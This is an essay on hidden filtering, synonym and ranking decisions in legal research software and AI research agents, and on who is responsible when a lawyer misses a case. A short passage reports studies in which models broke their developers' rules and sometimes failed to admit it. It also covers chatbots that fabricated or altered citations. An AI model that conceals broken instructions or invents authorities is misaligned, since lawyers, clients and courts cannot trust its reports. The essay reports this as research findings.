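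On May 29, 2026, Social Law Library told its members that they could still choose "Return to Fastcase 7" from a menu. The library did not mention the sliders, but they probably still work in Fastcase 7.

The sliders do not seem to have carried over to the new platform. The State Bar of Arizona's *vLex Fastcase Quick Reference Guide* (2025) lists three ways to sort results, by relevance, date or number of citations. vLex's user guide (2024) has a similar list and no adjustable weights. The South Carolina Bar's *vLex Fastcase Legal Research* says the new platform includes everything members had in Fastcase 7, which, taken literally, would include the sliders. Guides do leave things out, but Fastcase had promoted this feature as the first of its kind in legal research, so two guides are unlikely to have omitted it by accident. Sorting is a poor substitute because a user who sorts by date, for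 example, gives no weight to the other factors.

### Research plans and search logs

Adjustable weights suit a ranked list, but a research agent makes most of its choices before there is anything to rank. It can show the user a plan and wait for her approval. Google's Gemini Deep Research, a general-purpose agent, has worked this way since its release in December 2024.

In the invented run on the trucking question, a plan would have shown the lawyer that the agent intended to research state case law, federal safety rules and industry practice. She could have taken a few minutes to add the shipper's liability or tell the agent to consult a treatise on trucking law. Correcting the finished report would have meant running the research again. But the plan would not have shown her that the agent would skip the appeals court opinion, stop researching unsafe loads after one search and end the research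 too early, because it made those decisions after she would have approved the plan. The agent could ask for approval again before departing from the plan, though if it asked often, she might approve its requests without reading them.

A full search log would record those later decisions by listing every query as the software ran it, the collections and filters, and the documents set aside. The closest feature in the vLex guide is a history page, which lists the user's searches and the documents she has viewed, but not what the software did.

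LLRX's *How Can We Help To Free Legal Research From Algorithmic Bias?* describes two law students who ran the same search in the same service, with the same jurisdiction and content selected, and got different results. Their instructor could not tell them why, because the vendor keeps its algorithms secret. If the software had logged its actions, she could have compared the two logs to see where they first differed, which could have explained the different results.

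Hardly anyone would read a whole log. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question in Vals AI's test, and each call might return a dozen documents. A log is more useful once someone has a specific doubt, such as whether the agent searched a case-law database at all. But the user sees the log too late to change the search, unless they can edit a step and run the rest again. The log also doesn't show why the agent set a case aside, and the agent's own explanation may be inaccurate. If no query retrieved the supreme court's decision, it won't appear even among the rejected documents.

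### Four kinds of decision to disclose

Since nobody can read everything, a vendor needs some way to organize what it tells users. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies the use of algorithms in journalism, distinguishes four basic kinds of decision that algorithms make, and Mart applies them to legal databases:

- Prioritization emphasizes some items at the expense of others, as ranking does.
- Classification puts an item in a category, such as a West topic or "overruled".
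- Association links one thing to another, such as "landlord" to "lessor".
- Filtering includes or excludes items by a rule, such as a default jurisdiction or a top-k cut-off.

Mart calls disclosing all four decisions "algorithmic accountability". Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* points out that software may chain these decisions together. In the earlier data-breach example, the editors' classification affected the ranking, so a vendor that disclosed only the ranking formula would leave out the classification step that came first.

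Filtering may deserve the most attention because vendors differ so much in what they count as a match. According to the *ABA Journal* article, the same searches returned a median of 1,000 cases on Lexis Advance and 70 on Fastcase.

Here is what a disclosure might look like for one invented search, "driver duty inspect sealed load".

| Kind of decision | What the software did | What the user can change |
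|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Searched this state's courts from 1950 on. Hid 43 unpublished opinions. Kept the 200 best matches. Did not require "sealed". | Choose other courts or dates, show the 43 opinions, see more matches, or require the word |
| Association | Added "cargo", "freight" and "trucker". | Remove any of these or add others |
| Classification | Read the query as ordinary language about negligence. | Switch to terms and connectors or pick another subject |
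| Prioritization | Ranked cases mainly by how close together the words are, then by citations, court and date. Gave a little weight to past users' clicks. | Sort by court or date, or ignore the clicks |

The disclosure doesn't include the supreme court's decision, because the software didn't detect that it had missed anything. But a lawyer who knows trucking might notice that the added words do not include "commercial motor vehicle operator", a phrase she has seen in other cases. She could add it with a click and find the decision.

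At the earlier rate of $300 an hour, reading the table for half a minute would cost $2.50, so the disclosure would pay for itself if it prevented one $50,000 loss in every 20,000 searches. A product could also show only the filtering line at first, since it covers the decisions most likely to exclude a case, and show the rest when the user asks.

The Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability* suggests asking when an algorithm is known to fail. A vendor could list the known failures once on a help page, with entries such as LexisNexis's note that a search for "money" does not find "monies".

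### Secrecy, manipulation and overload

The Tow Center's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* lists three obstacles to such disclosures: trade secrets, manipulation, and the mental effort of understanding something complex.

On trade secrets, Mart argues that users need to know in general terms what an algorithm favors, and that a vendor can tell them this without publishing its code. When she asked LexisNexis how Lexis Advance handled jurisdictions, the company released a list of questions and answers that, in her view, gave away no secrets. vLex's *Result ranking*, a current example of general disclosure, names four factors: the match with the search terms, the legal status of the source, the number of citations and how users interact with documents.

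The sample disclosure goes further than either, because it shows what happened to one query. A competitor could run thousands of queries and copy the added words into its own thesaurus, which would hurt a company that spent years compiling one. But Westlaw already lets users choose from a list of synonyms in its terms-and-connectors mode, so Thomson Reuters evidently considers the risk acceptable there. The sample does not reveal the exact weights.

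Whether someone can manipulate the results depends on what the software ranks. A business can rewrite its website to rank higher on Google, but it can't rewrite a court's opinion. It could try to influence usage data by having its lawyers repeatedly open and print favorable cases. Fastcase told its users that it counted these actions, which could help a manipulator, but it also let users give them less weight. Manipulation is a greater danger for research agents that search the open web, where anyone can publish an article written to attract them. A vendor would therefore have good reason to be vague about how its agent chooses web pages, but much less reason to hide which courts it searched.

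The risk of overloading users is the hardest objection to dismiss, and the evidence on whether explanations help people is mixed. In *A Case for Interaction*, Koenemann and Belkin (1996) gave 64 inexperienced searchers a program that could add words to a query based on documents the user had marked as relevant. One version added the words invisibly, another displayed them afterwards, and a third let the user choose which to add. Adding words automatically improved the results, and giving searchers more control made their searches more efficient without making the results worse. The experiment is old and did not involve lawyers, but its three versions closely match hiding a decision, showing it and letting the user change it.

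Explanations can also make people too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people work with an AI system on several tasks, including questions from the law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was right. vLex tells users that understanding its ranking "builds confidence" in their research, but more confidence may not help if the search has missed the controlling case. A line such as "did not require 'sealed'" might be safer than an argument for the results, because the user can check it. Nobody appears to have tested this with lawyers or published how many Fastcase users ever moved a slider.

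### What AI developers ask of their models

Lawyers increasingly get their research from general-purpose models, so the rules set by those models' developers also affect what a user learns. On September 17, 2026, OpenAI released Astra for Law, a GPT-6 model tailored for legal work, along with 26 plugins from legal technology companies, including Thomson Reuters (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*).

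OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The 2025 editions tell a model to state its assumptions or ask a question when a request is unclear. The model must also either help as well as it can or say where it is falling short.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. If Claude declines part of a task, it should not pass off a watered-down answer as a full one. A company that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude does, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so they can look elsewhere.

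Both sets of rules have the same gap as MCAIR's, because an agent that never looked for the supreme court's opinion would have no failure to report. And if a plugin's search engine drops "sealed" before returning its results, the model that writes the answer may have no record of the change and so be unable to disclose it. Rules for models therefore can't replace disclosure by the companies that run the databases.

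Models don't always follow the rules they are given. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines, using AI models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to report separately, after each answer, whether it had followed its instructions. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. Newer models have replaced those used in both studies, and neither study tested legal research. Such a report might still be useful there, because the model must go through the user's instructions one at a time, including any that the answer doesn't mention.

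### What users can do by themselves

A user can check a search without the vendor's help by running it in a second database. Jenkins Law Library, Harvard Library Innovation Lab and Mart all recommend using more than one. Many lawyers can do this at no extra cost. According to LawSites' *Legal Research Service Decisis Makes Inroads Against Fastcase* (2025), Fastcase became the research provider for the bar associations of all 50 states after it bought a competitor in 2021, which gave it more than 1 million users out of an estimated 1.3 million American lawyers. Decisis, a newer rival, has since expanded to 20 bar associations. A lawyer who pays for Westlaw may already have a second database through her bar membership, where she can run the same query and look for cases that Westlaw didn't return.

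A literal search works best after a researcher has read a few cases, because the judges' wording gives her synonyms she might not have thought of. If one opinion refers to a "commercial motor vehicle operator", she can search for that phrase in quotation marks.

She can also follow citations in both directions, which doesn't depend on wording. According to the State Bar of Arizona guide, vLex Fastcase lists the sources a case relies on under "Cited Authorities" and the later cases that cite it under "Cited In". Suppose she has found a trial-court decision from 2015. If the state's supreme court ruled on sealed loads in 2010, the trial court should have cited that ruling, so it should be listed under "Cited Authorities". If the supreme court ruled in 2020, she has to look under "Cited In" instead.

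One starting point may not be enough. Suppose the supreme court's 2020 opinion cited only three of the fifteen trial-court decisions she found. If she picks one of the fifteen at random and checks its later citations, she has a 20 percent chance of finding the opinion. If she checks five, the chance is about 74 percent, and if she checks all fifteen, she is certain to find it. But if the supreme court cited none of them, this method won't lead her to the opinion directly, and she will need different search terms or the second database.

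## Who is responsible for a decision the lawyer did not know about

If the trucking lawyer files a brief that omits the state supreme court's decision, her client may lose the motion because of a product designer's choice. The client has no contract with the designer's company, so he will normally hold his lawyer responsible. Professional rules, court rulings and the vendors' terms mostly place the responsibility on her too.

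### The lawyer's professional duties

Four of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, affect how a lawyer may use search software, though none is specifically about it.

Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes the "thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". The word "reasonably" means that a lawyer can miss a case and still have been competent. Under a comment that the association expanded in 2012, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

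Rule 5.3 covers help from people who are not lawyers, including outside companies. A supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the helper's conduct is compatible with her own duties. She is responsible for the helper's misconduct only if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. The rule refers to a "person", so it applies to software only by analogy. By that analogy, she would not be responsible under any of those conditions for a decision she never knew about. She would still have to supervise the software, which mostly means testing it and checking its output.

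Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to consult her client about how she will pursue his goals and to explain enough for him to make informed decisions. She can tell him that she searched only one database, but not that the software ignored the word "sealed" if she doesn't know it did.

Rule 3.3, on candor toward the court, forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of law. It also requires lawyers to disclose adverse authority, but only authority "known to the lawyer". The Model Rules define knowledge as actual knowledge, though a disciplinary body may infer it from the circumstances. The trucking lawyer therefore hasn't broken this rule if she never found the supreme court's decision. The judge Victoria Sharp (2025) explains in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* that English solicitors have a similar duty, limited to cases they are aware of. Whether the trucking lawyer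 did anything wrong depends mainly on whether her research was competent.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512 and later guidance

The bar association's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512*, published in July 2024. The committee's opinions are influential but don't bind courts or state bars. According to the opinion, lawyers must maintain a reasonable, up-to-date understanding of the capabilities and limits of the specific tool they use, but they don't need to become AI experts.

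Some lawyers fall well short of this. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that one told a New York appellate court he had used AI-assisted research tools but did not recall which. He probably did not understand the limits of a tool he could not name. But even a diligent lawyer can learn only what the vendor discloses or what she can find by testing.

The opinion makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants AI to summarize a large set of contracts can first test it on a few of them. If those summaries are accurate, she may not have to read every contract. This works because she has all the contracts, whereas a lawyer searching Westlaw can't sample the cases it left out. The opinion also suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience gives her a reasonable basis for trusting it. But the STAIRS experiment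 showed that experience is a poor guide to whether a search has found everything.

The opinion goes further than the text of Rule 3.3 by including a failure to cite controlling authority among the errors a lawyer must correct before filing AI output in court. It does not explain how she would notice that failure. It also requires her to tell the client about her use of AI if he asks, or if the output will influence a significant decision, such as one based on an AI prediction of the lawsuit's outcome.

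Later guidance has concentrated on false citations. The Washington State Bar Association's advisory opinion 202505 covers competent use of AI and candor to courts, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). In England, Sharp held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the accuracy of the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or going to court. So does a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research.

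Her list of authoritative sources includes the National Archives' database of judgments and those of reputable legal publishers. A lawyer can use any of these to check whether a cited case exists. But the publishers' databases also make hidden decisions, so searching one is a much weaker check on whether the research is complete.

### The user who thought Bard was a search engine

Judge Jesse Furman's ruling in *United States of America v. Michael Cohen* (2024) deals most directly with a user's misunderstanding. Cohen, a disbarred lawyer who had once worked for Donald Trump, had served a prison sentence and wanted to end his supervised release early. His lawyer, David Schwartz, filed a motion citing three court decisions that had supposedly granted such requests, but none of the decisions existed.

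Cohen had obtained the cases and their summaries from Google Bard, a chatbot now called Gemini. He said he had understood Bard to be a "super-charged search engine" and did not realize it could generate fake citations that looked real. He had no access to Westlaw and trusted Schwartz to check the cases. Schwartz did not check them because he thought they came from Danya Perry, an experienced trial lawyer who had commented on an earlier draft. Schwartz said he would have researched them if he had known Cohen was the source. Perry discovered the problem after she joined the case and could not verify the citations.

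Furman sanctioned no one. He was surprised that Cohen had misunderstood Bard, given the publicity about such tools and Google's warnings on the site, but he had no basis to doubt that Cohen believed the cases were real. He also spared Cohen because the court had not warned him that he might face sanctions and because, as a client, he was entitled to rely on his lawyer.

The judge called Schwartz's conduct "certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent" and placed the primary fault on him, but did not sanction him. In that court, a judge who raises the possibility of sanctions on his own initiative must find bad faith, and Schwartz had made an honest mistake. The government's lawyers had also missed the false cases when they read the motion and wrote a response.

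The ruling therefore excused a client for misunderstanding a tool but did not decide whether a lawyer could use the same excuse. Schwartz was mistaken about who had found the cases and didn't know that AI was involved.

### Writing tools and plug-ins

Other courts have dealt with lawyers who did misunderstand a tool. James Johnson, a court-appointed defense lawyer in an Alabama federal criminal case, used a service called Ghostwriter Legal to research a motion. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary of *United States v. McGee* (2025), he knew that ChatGPT could invent cases but told the court that he considered Ghostwriter Legal a "reliable research program". *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* reports that the service was a plug-in for Microsoft Word and that he had chosen it over Fastcase, which he could use through the state bar. Johnson knew the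 general risk but did not recognize it in the product he was using, like the lawyers who know that software ranks their results but not that it has dropped a word.

Judge Terry Moorer fined Johnson $5,000 and called his misconduct "more than mere recklessness", Fox News reports. In an order that 1819 News quotes, the judge compared using AI to supervising a subordinate's work and said that a lawyer is "absolutely responsible" for the citations. Johnson's client lost confidence in him and asked for a new lawyer, even though this would delay the case considerably.

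In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer wrote his own brief and then asked ChatGPT to improve the wording. He told the Daily Journal that he hadn't known "such a thing as hallucinations existed" and had checked only the format before filing. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated, according to WisBlawg (2025), a University of Wisconsin law library blog. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, an Oklahoma case, a lawyer used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive. He explained errors in 11 filings by saying that it had changed his citations, according to Ropes & Gray.

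These lawyers thought they had delegated only the wording, but the software had also changed the legal authorities. They would have seen this from a list of changes or by comparing the two drafts.

The California court fined Noland's lawyer $10,000 even though it accepted that he had not acted intentionally. It published its opinion to warn that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", according to AM 1380 The Answer's *CA court hits lawyer with $10K fine for AI citations, issues warning*. The rule applies to citations from any source and is stricter than the ABA opinion's suggestion that legal products may need less checking. The stricter rule is easier to defend, given the error rates that researchers have measured in such products.

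Lawyers can't always tell which piece of software caused an error. In *Vickie Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, all nine citations in a brief were faulty. Four of the cited cases did not support the legal claim, four came with invented quotations, and one didn't exist. Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* reports that the lawyer, Glenn Ellis, first suspected that the writing tools Grammarly and ProWritingAid had inserted the errors and that Lexis+ AI had failed to catch them. He later told the court that he had found the cases with an AI legal research tool, and that either he or the tool might have turned descriptions of the cases into quotations.

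Judge Amit Mehta did not need to decide which explanation was right, because he considered it reckless that Ellis had relied on the research tool alone and checked nothing. Ellis had to pay the other side's costs for two filings. The statute he applied requires at least recklessness in Washington, but Furman held that it requires bad faith in New York. The same unchecked brief could therefore lead to a penalty in Washington but not in New York.

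Sarah Forey, an English barrister who cited fictitious cases in a housing dispute, gave perhaps the clearest account of a lawyer unknowingly delegating work to software. According to New Law Journal, she said she might have searched Google or Safari without realizing that the results included AI-generated summaries. The court did not accept this explanation and referred her to her regulator, but it chose not to begin contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior. In a companion case, a solicitor had relied on false citations from his client, much as Schwartz had, and the court referred him to his regulator too.

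### What ignorance changed

A lawyer's ignorance of the tool did not shift responsibility to the software or its maker in any of these rulings. An honest mistake could still reduce the penalty or, in New York, prevent one, but pretending to be ignorant made things worse. In May 2026, an Alabama judge suspended a lawyer from practicing in his district for six months after the lawyer "pleaded ignorance" and then deleted his ChatGPT account, according to Law360's *Ala. Atty Suspended Over 'Atrocious' Bid To Cover Up AI Use* (2026). Deleting the account may also have destroyed the best record of what the tool had done.

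Courts disagree about whether lawyers are responsible when they did not know that a colleague had used AI. In *Athena*, Mehta took no action against Ellis's co-counsel. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that a different judge sanctioned four lawyers in a patent case, although it was undisputed that only one had used ChatGPT and that the others were unaware. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania likewise found fault in its opinion with both a senior lawyer who had not read the cases in a junior colleague's memorandum and the local lawyer who signed it at her request.

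These outcomes are easier to justify because the lawyers did not need to understand the software to catch the errors. Forey's brief cited a case called *El Gendi* with a reference number that belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Anyone who looked up the number would have seen the problem within a minute.

### Why courts have not ruled on omitted cases

No published ruling appears to penalize a lawyer because research software silently left out a controlling case. Researcher Damien Charlotin's database lists more than 1,600 court cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations, usually fabricated citations, according to the law firm Steptoe. The errors are becoming harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. A judge can still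 find those errors by reading the cited case, but can't find an omitted case that way because the brief doesn't cite it.

If the trucking lawyer's opponent finds the supreme court's decision, he will cite it and probably win the motion. The judge will see a weak argument and have no particular reason to ask how the lawyer searched. If the opponent misses the decision too, nobody in the courtroom will know it exists. In *Noland*, for example, the opposing lawyers did not notice even the fabricated citations, and the California court refused to award their side legal fees for that reason.

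Existing law could still apply to an omission. A lawyer who signs a brief in a federal trial court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who argued that drivers have no duty to inspect after a single careless search might fail that test. The client could also sue the lawyer for malpractice. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a $100,000 verdict against a divorce lawyer who had failed to claim a wife's share of her husband's military retirement benefits. The court expected lawyers to know elementary legal principles and to discover other rules that "standard research techniques" would readily reveal. The standard reference works of the time would have alerted the divorce lawyer to the issue.

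That test is harder to apply to a search with hidden decisions because, as Mart's comparison showed, two lawyers can use the same technique in different databases and get different cases. Suppose the trucking lawyer typed a sensible query into Westlaw, read the first 20 cases and checked each with the citator. An expert witness might well testify that competent lawyers research this way. If so, her standard research would not readily have revealed the supreme court's decision, and she was not negligent.

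The client would also have to prove that the missing case would have changed the result. If he claimed that the lawyer should have used better search terms, both sides would need to know what the software did with the terms she used. Without a log, they could only run the search again, and the vendor might have changed the product since then.

### What European rules cover

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III lists as high-risk those systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

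A research tool that a law firm uses to advise clients or write briefs is not high-risk under this provision, but the same software may be high-risk when a court uses it. The classification depends on the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions and advertising, so a vendor that markets an AI research agent to judges may owe them duties that it doesn't owe law firms.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, its limitations and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

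Under these rules, a judge researching sealed loads could get a published accuracy figure and a warning that the tool sometimes misses unusual wording. The rules don't clearly require a notice that the tool ignored "sealed" in her query. A right to disregard the output also doesn't help her find a case that the output omits.

Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or only preparing for an assessment that a person will make. The act's introductory recitals list file-handling tools, including those for searching and indexing, as examples of what might count as preparation.

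A vendor could argue that its software only gathers cases for the judge to evaluate. That argument is fairly strong for a plain keyword search and weak for an agent that writes a conclusion about the law. A ranked list is somewhere in between, because leaving out a controlling case can change the judgment even if the judge evaluates everything she sees. The provider makes the initial assessment itself and must document it.

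None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and set a date of August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

An older European document addresses the problem more directly. In December 2018, a commission of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. Its fifth principle, "under user control", calls for users to be "informed actors and in control of the choices made". Legal professionals should be able to go back at any time to the court decisions and data behind a result. The charter addresses private companies as well as courts, and it encourages using AI to improve case-law search, so the principle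 applies to a law firm's research tool. But the charter isn't binding and doesn't specify what software should show its user.

### What vendors accept by contract

Vendors' standard contracts place most of the risk on the customer. Recent versions of Thomson Reuters' general terms make customers solely responsible for reviewing any output and for decisions based on it, and limit the company's liability to roughly what the customer paid for the service over 12 months. LexisNexis' general terms exclude liability for loss caused by errors or omissions in its online services. Large firms may be able to negotiate better terms.

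Suppose the trucking lawyer pays $500 a month for her subscription. Even if she could prove that a defect in the software caused her client's $50,000 loss, a limit of 12 months' fees would cap her claim at $6,000. Her malpractice insurer might cover the rest if she was negligent. If she was not, the client would probably bear the loss.

Such terms are common in commercial software and have a sensible basis. A vendor that charges $500 a month can't know whether a search concerns a parking fine or a billion-dollar merger, and it would have to raise its prices to insure against a mistake on the merger. The terms are harder to reconcile with the advertising. Thomson Reuters compares CoCounsel's work to that of a senior associate, but a firm is responsible to its clients for a senior associate's mistakes, while the standard terms make the customer responsible for the software's mistakes.

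The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. But it covers only injury, property damage and some loss of data, so a client whose only loss from a lawsuit is money could not use it against a legal research company.

### Whether it is fair to hold the lawyer responsible

There are good reasons to make the lawyer answer to the court and the client. She chose the product, she knows what is at stake, and the client hired her partly because he can't evaluate research himself. If ignorance were an excuse, lawyers would also have a reason to avoid learning how their tools work. These reasons are enough to hold her responsible for a false citation, because reading the case takes little time and nearly always exposes the error.

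They are weaker for a hidden omission. Suppose a hidden rule makes a product miss a controlling case in one of every 10,000 searches, and each miss costs a client $50,000. A lawyer could check each search with ten minutes in a second database, which costs $50 at the earlier rate of $300 an hour. Even if that check always found the missing case, lawyers would spend $500,000 to prevent one $50,000 loss. Suppose also that customers run a million searches a year and the vendor could find and correct the rule for $200,000. The correction would prevent 100 misses, or $5 million in losses, in the first year.

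The numbers are invented, and the comparison understates the value of a second search, which would also catch omissions with other causes. But one repair by the vendor protects every customer, while each lawyer has to pay for her own check on every search. Punishing the lawyer would also do little to get the rule corrected. She might demand better software, but, as Sheppard points out, customers can't easily compare the hidden parts of products.

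A fairer arrangement would keep the lawyer responsible to the court and client for reasonable research, and make the vendor responsible to the lawyer for losses from a software decision the vendor knew about and did not disclose. Vendors would then have something close to an agent's duty to inform. They would also have a reason to tell users what the software did, because doing so would avoid this liability.

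Vendors might respond by burying every possible decision in a long help page, so a disclosure should count only if the user sees it with the results that the decision affects. If the software displays "did not require 'sealed'" above the list and the trucking lawyer ignores it, she has made the decision herself, and it is fair to hold her responsible.
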